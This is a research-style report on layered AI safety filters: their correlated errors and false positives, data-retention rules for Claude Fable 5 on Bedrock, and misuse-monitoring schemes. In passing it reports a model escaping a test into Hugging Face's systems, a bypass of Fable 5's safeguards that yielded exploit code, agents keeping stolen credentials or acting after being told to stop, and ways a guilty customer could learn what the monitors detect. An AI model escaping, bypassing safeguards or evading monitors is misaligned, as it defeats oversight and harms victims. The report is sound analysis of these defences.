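Suppose a reseller and an integrator each run a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and misses 20% of harmful ones, and that the two filters' errors are independent. Together they block 3.96% of harmless requests (1 − 0.98 × 0.98) and miss 4% of harmful ones (0.2 × 0.2). Adding the second filter therefore cuts misses to a fifth and almost doubles false positives.

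Multiplying like this assumes that the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If both miss exactly the same requests, the pair still misses 20%. In between, the share that both miss depends on the correlation between their errors, usually written ρ. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that check the same request:

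joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each have a 20% miss rate, the probability that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That probability is 4% when ρ is 0 and 20% when ρ is 1.

Harmful requests are rare in most companies' traffic. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
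|---|---|---|
| One filter | about 20,000 | 80 |
| Two filters, independent errors | about 39,600 | 96 |
| Two filters, same misses but independent false positives | about 39,600 | 80 |
| Two filters, all errors the same | about 20,000 | 80 |
| Block only when two independent filters agree | about 400 | 64 |

The first filter blocks 250 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. The second catches 16 more harmful requests but also blocks about 19,600 more harmless ones, or more than 1,200 for each additional catch. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified to stop instructions for a weapon, but hardly to stop rude language.

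Stacking two filters works worst when both miss the same harmful requests but wrongly block different legitimate ones, because the second filter then doubles the disruption to the customer without adding any safety.

Blocking only when both filters agree would remove nearly all the false positives but increase misses. To do this, one company must see both verdicts before anything is blocked. When a reseller and an integrator each block independently, the customer always gets the false positives of both filters. Azure's annotate-only mode would let an approved customer combine the verdicts itself.

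These totals are sensitive to the assumed 2%. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.08% for one recent safety classifier on plainly harmless material such as school mathematics and simple programming tasks. Two independent filters with that rate would block about 1,600 harmless requests in the million. A single filter with the error rates of Unit 42's Platform 3 would block about 131,000.

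Because harmful requests are rare, filters also look better in benchmarks than they would in use. About 98% of what the single filter blocks is harmful in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, compared with 0.4% in the million requests. If a company sent every blocked request to a human reviewer, that person would read about 250 harmless requests for each harmful one.

### Do real filters fail together?

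An old experiment by the engineers John Knight and Nancy Leveson is a reason not to assume that failures are independent. They tested whether programs written separately to one specification would fail separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence allowed, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

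Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this assumption on five checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block.

Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rule list alone missed 13.4%, but the list and a judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. By Yang's measure, which converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, the two judges were worth about 1.3 layers and the rules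 plus a judge were worth about 2.

If the two filters in the million-request example had the same correlation as Yang's two judges, they would miss 10.9% of harmful requests instead of 4%. Together they would catch 89 of the 100 harmful requests, nine more than the first filter alone.

A filter's score when used alone was also a poor predictor of what it added to other filters. When Yang added patterns for cloud systems to the rule list, the list's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught a few that the judges missed.

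The evidence for the rule list's success has limits. The list's makers had tuned it on one of the three collections of actions and patched it after seeing failures on another. On the third, it missed more than half of the dangerous actions, and its errors were only about midway between independent and fully shared. Yang also studied agents' actions, and nobody was trying to defeat the checks. Still, most cloud content filters are trained classifiers, so a pair of them is probably more like two judges than like a judge and a rule list. A hospital may gain more from adding a pattern check for patient numbers than from adding a second general-purpose filter.

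Buying the second filter from another vendor may not help much either, because some requests are hard for all filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around a small, older model. Request difficulty accounted for 71% of the shared failures among pairs of safeguards that did not include the one dedicated classifier. Yang's estimates of this share for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

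The seven-layer stack also refused far more harmless requests than expected. On prompts designed to test for excessive refusal, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a 60% refusal rate from the layers' separate results but measured 83%. This may be because the layers ran in sequence and some altered the prompt, so later layers checked different text than they had when tested alone. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer refusals, but a company that wants to know its false-positive rate should measure it on the whole stack.

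A model's own training also overlaps with added filters. Unit 42 switched off the three platforms' filters on incoming prompts and used only the filters that check answers. These stopped two, one and none of the 123 malicious attempts. In many cases the model had already refused, so there was nothing to block, but the filters also missed some harmful answers that the models wrote.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

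False positives affect some users more than others. Doctors, security staff and dialect speakers have ordinary reasons to write things that resemble harmful text.

The evidence is thinnest for doctors. Kumar and colleagues name medical discussion as a likely source of false positives but give no separate rate for it, so complaints like the one about psychiatric notes remain the best guide. Medical software may also run into more wrongful blocks than a chat window, because one task can take many exchanges with the model. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of exchanges, a task with ten exchanges has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. Adding a second, independent filter with the same error rate raises that to 33%. These figures assume that errors are independent from one exchange to the next. In practice they cluster, since a phrase that triggers a filter once will probably do so again,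 so a psychiatrist might be blocked every day even if most doctors never notice the filter.

The closest measurements for security staff come from Unit 42, whose researchers found that filters on all three platforms tended to misjudge harmless code-review requests. These were the only harmless prompts that the input filters on Platforms 1 and 2 blocked. The researchers suspect that the filters mistook ordinary code for exploits. Analysts who ask a model to explain a real exploit are likely to be blocked more often.

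A refusal does the most harm during an attack. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused the forensic request. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions. Because the model itself refused, this is only indirect evidence about added filters, but a refusal from a filter would delay an analyst just as much. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready, though few teams have Hugging Face's experience of running models themselves.

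Filters can both block harmless speech and miss abuse when people use a dialect or a local language. Singlish speakers commonly say "jump down MRT track", a reference to Singapore's metro, to express frustration. Most of the filters Chua and colleagues tested treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. They warn that people may switch to standard English to avoid such blocks. Tamil speakers in Singapore would have had the opposite problem with Bedrock's filter, which let through nearly all the abuse in Tamil.

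## Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it put classifiers around the model and required that every prompt and answer be kept for 30 days on every platform that sold access. But as recently as April, AWS had told Bedrock customers that Bedrock neither stored their prompts and answers nor shared them with developers, that its abuse detection was fully automated, and that no person reviewed the text.

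Anthropic released two versions of the same model that day. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted customers, and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, went to everyone else. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share" to use Fable 5 on Bedrock. According to AWS's launch post, this setting let Bedrock keep customers' exchanges and share them with Anthropic, which required both retention and human review. AWS also warned in the post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

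### Anthropic's case for keeping the text

The retention rule applies to "Covered Models", Anthropic's name for models whose capabilities it considers much more useful and much riskier than those of earlier models. The rule changed data retention only for organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' chats.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of misuse that can be seen only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is about 95%. The other is a long campaign, such as espionage by a state or extortion with stolen data, in which each request may look like ordinary office work.

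Best-of-N jailbreaking can be detected without storing text. An attacker who sends those 300 variations will trigger the classifier about 297 times, and a count of blocked requests per account would expose the attack. AWS was already looking for recurring behaviour in its classifiers' results without storing any prompts. A campaign of harmless-looking requests is harder to detect and gives a stronger reason to store text, because it produces no flags to count and an investigator needs the text to reconstruct it later.

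Three days after the launch, Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the record helps it research and block jailbreaks. It also acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

Anthropic tried to limit those drawbacks with controls on the text it holds itself. By default, none of its staff can read retained exchanges. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example when an automated system has flagged one, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

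### What security and compliance staff objected to

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, published a detailed critique within days. He argued that Bedrock's whole value came from being a neutral broker between companies and model developers, and that AWS had given up that role. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, the data-protection term for a company that handles personal data for a customer's supplier. A customer that wanted Fable 5 would have to amend its data-processing agreements, update its list of sub-processors and recheck its legal basis for each use.

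Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. Amazon is an American company too, so Bedrock's customers already faced that law, but there would now be 30 days of text to hand over.

The condition was a more immediate problem for hospitals. InfoQ quoted a Bedrock user with health data whose organisation had a business associate agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and so could not legally share patients' details with Anthropic. A German user called the condition a "deal breaker". Both were forum comments, so they don't show how many customers had this difficulty.

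For customers who left the setting alone, Fable 5 stayed unavailable and older models worked as before. Farris's charge that AWS had broken its deal with customers is therefore too strong when applied to the work they were already running on Bedrock.

His complaint about the launch holds up better. AWS gave security teams no notice. Anyone whose access key had the right permission could change the setting for a whole account with one command. If that person used Mantle, a newer interface to Bedrock, AWS logged the change under a different name from other Bedrock activity, so a company's monitoring tools could miss it. AWS had designed a policy that let administrators block the setting across an organisation, but according to Farris it had not published the policy when it announced the model. AWS later advised customers to confine Fable 5 to a separate Bedrock project and keep their production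 work under zero retention.

### Two accounts of where the text would sit

AWS and Anthropic described the arrangement differently. The June version of AWS's *Data retention*, the manual page for the setting, said that AWS shared prompts and answers with Anthropic, which fits the warning in AWS's launch post. Anthropic told Bedrock customers that "retained data stays in AWS". AWS was also inconsistent, telling customers in a shorter launch notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS" (AWS, 2026).

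Farris suggested that both accounts could be true if the text was kept in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. In its June manual, AWS wrote that when it passed a request to another region (a group of data centres in one area), it stored the retained text in the region that processed the request. This supports Farris's reading, because it would be an odd thing to specify if the text was kept on Anthropic's own computers.

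For a bank or a hospital, though, where the data was held mattered less than who could read it. In Farris's interpretation, Anthropic's reviewers could still open flagged exchanges, which a contract with AWS alone did not cover.

### An order to one company

The US government intervened three days after the models went on sale. The events leading to this began when Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

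Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes Amazon calling officials on Thursday night to share its report, which makes the approach look more deliberate. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

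Amazon was the tester here, but it also resold the model and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found the bypass by attacking the model themselves, without using the 30-day record of customers' traffic.

At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get the government's approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", equivalent to sending it abroad. The order therefore covered a German engineer working in Texas, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees.

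The order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. AWS could hardly have checked instead, since it does not know users' citizenship. Employers may know their own staff's citizenship, but they had no time to build a check into their software.

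Anthropic had no access to the accounts in which AWS runs the models, so it had to ask AWS to switch them off on Bedrock. In a status notice posted at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). AWS gave this request as its reason, rather than an order to AWS itself. A company in Sweden that bought Fable 5 from Amazon therefore lost it about four hours after the US government wrote to Anthropic.

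Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed online, but switching to them wasn't always simple. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised readers to look for software that adopts the newest model automatically and for suppliers that might still be routing requests to a suspended model. It also recommended recording when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. Before moving work to another model, a company might have to check its promises to clients and any rules for its industry.

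#### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much weaker model.

Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

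The government did not set out its evidence in the letter. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, so the administration did not consider them national security threats. That explains why officials worried about the model's abilities in general, but it doesn't address the point that this bypass had not unlocked those abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude and said a quick fix or a pause would have avoided the order.

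### How each channel got the model back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

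| Model and channel | Access returned |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | From 26 June |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps and platform | 1 July |
| Fable 5, Amazon Bedrock | 1 July, by at least one route |
| Fable 5, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Soon after 1 July |

Anthropic had promised the cloud platforms' customers only that access would return "as quickly as possible". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, they regained it shortly after Anthropic's direct customers. On Bedrock the gap was very small. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Claude, describes in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) getting an answer from the model through AWS's Virginia region on the afternoon of 1 July, Japan time, which was before dawn in Washington. Box, which builds the model into its document-storage product, also lists 1 July as the release date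 in its *AWS Claude Fable 5 model card*.

Other routes through Bedrock still failed. The Mantle interface returned an error stating that the model did not exist, and a request from the Tokyo region failed because the retention mode was "default". Classmethod's tester could not identify the cause of the Tokyo error. According to AWS's current manual, a retention setting applies only in the region where the customer makes it, so the tester had probably changed it for Virginia but not for Tokyo.

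Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Amazon's test thus led to stricter safeguards for the model's users on every channel.

### Amazon's staff replace Anthropic's

The return in July left the dispute over data sharing unresolved. AWS changed the arrangement with the next model, Fable 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026. According to its launch post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, the model required a retention mode called "aws_review", under which Amazon personnel carry out the human review. In a roundup on 7 September, AWS (2026) described this mode as new, called "provider_data_share" a legacy setting and stated that Bedrock does not share customers' data with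 the developer. The new mode therefore dates from 1 September, although AWS may have stopped sharing data before then.

The same rule now covers the original Fable 5. Anthropic still insists on the retention and the review, but receives none of the text.

AWS's abuse-detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but in the current version of its data-retention manual, AWS writes that it may review data "on any request". A customer who gives permission under the manual's wording agrees to broader review than the abuse-detection page describes, so a hospital or law firm might ask AWS to confirm the narrower rule in writing.

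The time limit is also not entirely clear, because AWS keeps the text for "up to" 30 days while Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires "at least" 30. Both can be right only if AWS deletes everything at exactly 30 days. Anthropic also makes an exception for safety investigations, which can last longer.

The new arrangement removes Farris's main objection because Anthropic no longer reads Bedrock customers' text as a sub-processor. The hospital with an AWS agreement may not need another with Anthropic, though it should check that its existing agreement allows human review. The new arrangement does not restore April's promise that nobody at AWS would read or store anything.

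It also weakens the monitoring that Anthropic wanted. According to Anthropic's guidance, retained data on Google Cloud stays with Google in the same way. An attacker who divides a campaign between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's platform leaves each company with only part of the evidence. Amazon's reviewers may also be less able than Anthropic's to recognise a new way of bypassing Anthropic's classifiers.

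### An account set to "none"

Bedrock now has four retention modes, which AWS ranks from least to most permissive: none, default, aws_review and provider_data_share. The customer's mode limits what AWS may do with the text. Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock refuses a request if the customer's mode ranks below it.

Suppose a bank has set its account to "none" because it wants no text stored, and one of its programs calls Fable 5. The model requires at least "aws_review", which is two steps higher, so Bedrock rejects the call. The older of Bedrock's two interfaces returns a "ValidationException" error. Mantle, the newer one, lists the model as "unavailable".

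The program then calls Opus 4.8, whose minimum is "none". Bedrock accepts the request, returns an answer and stores neither. The bank has lost access to the stronger model, but its rule against storage is enforced automatically.

If the bank decides it needs Fable 5 and raises the account to "aws_review", Bedrock still stores nothing from the bank's use of Opus 4.8. It keeps no data for any model that can run without retention, however much retention the account allows.

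| Account's mode | Call to Fable 5 | Call to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Refused | Answered, nothing stored |
| default | Refused | Answered, nothing stored |
| aws_review | Answered, stored for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review | Answered, nothing stored |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | Same as under aws_review | Answered, nothing stored |

The bank can also leave the account at "none" and raise the mode for a single project, because a project's setting takes precedence over the account's. That would let one approved team use Fable 5 while everyone else's calls fail. But projects exist only on Mantle. If the team's software uses the older interface, the bank has to raise the mode for the whole account in that region. Any program in the account can then send text to Fable 5, and AWS will store that text. Administrators can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy that rejects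 any mode other than "none".

A fifth value, "inherit", is not part of the ranking. A project set to "inherit" uses the account's setting, and an account set to "inherit" uses the model's default. New accounts start on "inherit", so customers cannot call Fable 5 or have a 30-day record kept until they change the setting.

The worked example would have gone differently under the manual AWS published in June, which listed only "default" and "provider_data_share" as permitted modes for Opus 4.8. Taken literally, that list meant an account set to "none" could not call Opus 4.8 at all, even though AWS assured customers on the same page that nothing had changed for older models. The current list is consistent with that assurance.

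Customers who switched to "provider_data_share" in June can keep using Fable without changing anything, and AWS treats them as if they had chosen "aws_review". They would still do well to switch to "aws_review", because their current setting permits AWS to share text with developers. AWS does not do so today, but it could resume sharing without asking them again.

An account set to "none" can call Fable 5 if AWS has approved it for zero retention on the model, in which case "none" appears among the model's permitted modes. According to AWS, Anthropic managed these exemptions in October. By late November, AWS was granting them to customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring scheme, and directing enquiries to its own account teams. The exemption runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's abuse-detection page.

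Fable 5.2, which Anthropic designated a Covered Model on 9 November 2026, is subject to the same rules as its two predecessors. AWS's current manual lists it among the models that require "aws_review". AWS's abuse-detection page lists only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but this is probably an oversight, since the manual includes 5.2 and Anthropic applies its retention policy to every Covered Model on every platform.

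### The lighter rule for OpenAI's models

Data retention on Bedrock also applies to OpenAI models. In June, a forum user quoted in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos* pointed out that AWS already kept some traffic to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. AWS has since extended that rule to all OpenAI models on Bedrock except four whose weights anyone can download.

| | OpenAI's models | Fable 5 and its successors |
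|---|---|---|
| What AWS keeps for up to 30 days | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | All traffic |
| Who examines it | Automated systems | Automated systems and, in some cases, AWS staff |
| Does the developer receive it? | No | No |
| How to get zero retention | Eligible customers ask AWS | Customers eligible for Anthropic's scheme ask AWS |

AWS blocks any request to a model that requires retention, so it should also refuse requests to these OpenAI models from an account set to "none", unless the account has an exemption. Customers may also wrongly assume that switching off a separate option, "store", guarantees zero retention. This option controls whether they can retrieve an earlier response, and AWS warns that with it off, some models may still keep text for safety review where the customer cannot see it.

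In the earlier example of a million requests, a single filter flagged about 20,000 harmless requests and 80 of the 100 harmful ones. AWS would store only these flagged requests under the OpenAI rule, but it would store the full million under the Fable rule, including the 20 harmful requests that the filter missed. If those 20 were part of a slow campaign of harmless-looking requests, AWS would have no stored text to reconstruct the campaign from on an OpenAI model.

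## Misuse monitoring run inside the customer's cloud

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP). Both systems look for misuse across many requests without either AI company holding readable copies of the customer's text. In the main version of each, the customer stores its prompts and answers in a cloud account it controls, automated software analyses them, and the customer receives an alert if the software finds signs of misuse. Both companies still call this zero data retention, although the customer now keeps the text and the phrase used to mean that nobody did.

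### What the banks wanted

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its staff had finished an internal report by 2 April 2026 on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. After regulated customers objected to the 30-day rule it introduced in June, Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers. It consulted every globally systemically important US bank and worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

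These customers wanted help watching for misuse by AI agents, as large companies have long done with their own staff. But they objected to having one more company hold their data, because they would have to notify all their clients and make the contract changes that Farris described.

Anthropic's customers also objected to outsiders reading the text. They accepted that a person should check what the software flags, to confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But many work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or reports on drug safety, so they wanted their own employees, who already have the training and clearance, to do the review.

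Eight ARC members negotiated the details with Anthropic, including who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a person may look. Wells Fargo said of the result, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

OpenAI gives the same reason for looking across requests as Anthropic gave for its retention rule. An employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* described requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Pogorelec cites a real operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Both companies also want to catch agents that misbehave unprompted, for example by continuing to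 act after a user tells them to stop.

The developers' best argument for persuading a bank to accept monitoring is that it can detect stolen credentials, since the bank would be a victim of the theft and would want to know about it. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's gives figures for how much misuse the longer-term monitoring catches.

### A stolen key, step by step

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key for Claude Fable 5.2. Over four nights, the thief uses the model to list a logistics company's servers, explain an error message from an old login page, tidy up a script that tries passwords, and summarise the script's output. Each request could have come from a legitimate security tester, and the classifiers that check single requests let all four through.

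Customers can choose each of the three options in EFS separately, and the bank has turned on all of them: storage in its own account, encryption with its own keys, and fully automated review. After each answer, the exchange goes into the bank's storage as part of what Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls "Sealed Safety Data". According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once it is there.

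Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the bank's traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. For example, they might notice that a key normally used to summarise loan files is now being used at night to probe another company's servers. The software must read the text to detect this, so the bank has to let it decrypt the record. The bank is protected because no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the record.

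The software now creates a "Safety Case", a report of the suspected misuse that contains neither prompts nor answers. The bank's security team can fetch the report from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that collects the team's other security alerts. Because the report leaves out the text, the team can share it without exposing a client's papers.

An analyst at the bank opens the underlying exchanges under the bank's access rules. She can check what Anthropic could not, such as whose key it was, whether that employee was at work, and whether anyone had hired the bank's staff to test the logistics company. She cancels the key. If the requests had come from an authorised test, she would have closed the case, and nobody outside the bank would have read the tester's work.

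It is less clear what goes back to Anthropic. In its September announcement, Anthropic said that flags go directly to the customer and that Anthropic employees need not review them. It did not say that customers must report their findings. Anthropic's systems may still record that they raised a flag. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, responses, logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

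A general clause in Anthropic's documentation lets the company keep exchanges for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged them, even with zero retention in place. Read literally, the clause would cover the exchanges that EFS is supposed to leave with the bank. That conflicts with the rest of what Anthropic has said about EFS, so a bank should ask for written confirmation that the clause does not apply.

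The bank also gives up some features. On Anthropic's own API, EFS customers cannot submit batches of requests for later processing or run Anthropic's hosted agents. If they use their own encryption keys, they also lose "structured outputs" on Fable and Mythos, a feature that forces an answer into a fixed format. Customers can see these restrictions because the software stops working. File uploads and code execution are riskier, since Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block them. Data that passes through those features falls outside the arrangement, and Anthropic may keep code-execution data for up to 30 days.

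Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Staff will probably cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. Anthropic designed the system with large companies that already have 24-hour security teams. A small clinic has the same privacy problem but may have nobody to read an alert at night.

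### Amazon, Google or Anthropic as operator

The company that runs the detection depends on how the customer buys Claude:

| Route to Claude | Who operates the safeguards | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Public beta |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Public beta |
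| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic, which runs Claude there | Not yet supported |

The product names make it easy to mistake which company processes the data. Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock both involve Amazon, but Anthropic processes the data on the first and AWS on the second. Google Cloud also sells Claude under two nearly identical names, with Anthropic processing the data in one case and Google in the other. A hospital that checks only which cloud it uses could sign its health-data agreement with the wrong company.

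On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the entire data flow stays within the cloud company's environment. EFS also removes the review by Amazon's staff that otherwise comes with Fable on Bedrock, because cloud employees cannot read the stored text either. Anthropic says it designed the controls to work the same way on every route. But if an attacker finds a new technique on Bedrock, Anthropic may not learn of it unless AWS or the customer tells it.

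Anthropic had promised support for Azure's storage service in September, but the beta supported only Amazon's and Google's. Until Azure support arrives, eligible Azure customers can use the temporary exemption for zero retention on Fable. Anthropic says other customers with zero retention in Foundry have to set up a separate Azure subscription with retention turned on to use the model.

Anthropic told applicants in September that filling in the request form did not guarantee access to EFS. The June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

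### OpenAI keeps the alert and the customer keeps the text

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026, nearly two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. It presented the system as an alternative to mandatory data retention, and Axios drew the same contrast in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve, and that customers wanted to be able to predict how developers would treat their content as models improved.

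PSP works much like EFS until the software finds a suspicious pattern. The customer then receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. In the example of the stolen key, OpenAI might learn that the bank's account had produced a severe cyber alert, but not which company the thief was attacking. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks the action is wrong can check its own records and, if it chooses, include the relevant exchanges in an appeal to OpenAI.

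A customer that appeals may therefore have to give up the privacy it signed up for, at least for the disputed text. A law firm that cannot show the text to outsiders would have to accept OpenAI's decision or argue against it without evidence.

OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, it was citing the white paper and a set-up guide in its developer documentation and listing PSP there as an available form of zero retention. Customers need OpenAI's approval and must configure storage they control.

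OpenAI also offers a version called "Private Retention", in which it stores the text on its own infrastructure. It can require this version for particular models and customers with advance written notice. In August OpenAI said that customers would control the encryption keys for text it stored and that its staff would have no copy. In its later documentation, OpenAI says that people will not review this text "unless required by applicable law". That exception makes sense only if OpenAI can get the text decrypted, perhaps by asking the customer, so buyers should find out how that would work.

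Private Retention may not keep everything either. For at least two of its interfaces, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and "a sample" of requests. Sampling saves storage but makes a slow campaign harder to detect. In the earlier example, a filter missed 20 harmful requests out of a million. If OpenAI kept one in 20 unflagged requests, it would on average keep one of those 20, too few to show a pattern.

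OpenAI describes PSP as a service for customers of its own API and lists no reseller, so the bank would have to buy directly from OpenAI to get it. On Azure and Bedrock, Microsoft's and AWS's own monitoring applies instead. Anthropic's system is available more widely, since it covers two of the three large clouds.

Customers cannot easily check that either system behaves as described. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part. Confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read, could help. Remote attestation can then give the customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running there.

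In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes both techniques for safety checks and lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a customer may have approved one version of the detection software, but the developer changes it whenever attackers change their methods.

### If the customer ignores the alert or is the attacker

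Sending alerts to the customer works well when a thief or rogue employee is misusing the model, but badly when the organisation itself is. A front company that uses Claude to plan intrusions would receive the Safety Case about its own activity, and could learn from it which tactics the software had detected.

Both companies still check customers before granting them access to these systems, and their classifiers still examine individual requests as they arrive. Under PSP, OpenAI can also act on the category and severity without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic has been less clear about what it would do. If its systems record the flags, it could suspend an account that keeps triggering them, but it would have to do so without its staff having read the text.

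OpenAI also reserves a stronger power, called "Safety Retention". When reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may withdraw zero retention from a specific customer on specific models, keep the text that its classifiers flag, and have people read it. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to a bank where one trader is misusing the model, but it also gives a guilty organisation the chance to stop or move elsewhere before OpenAI can collect any evidence.

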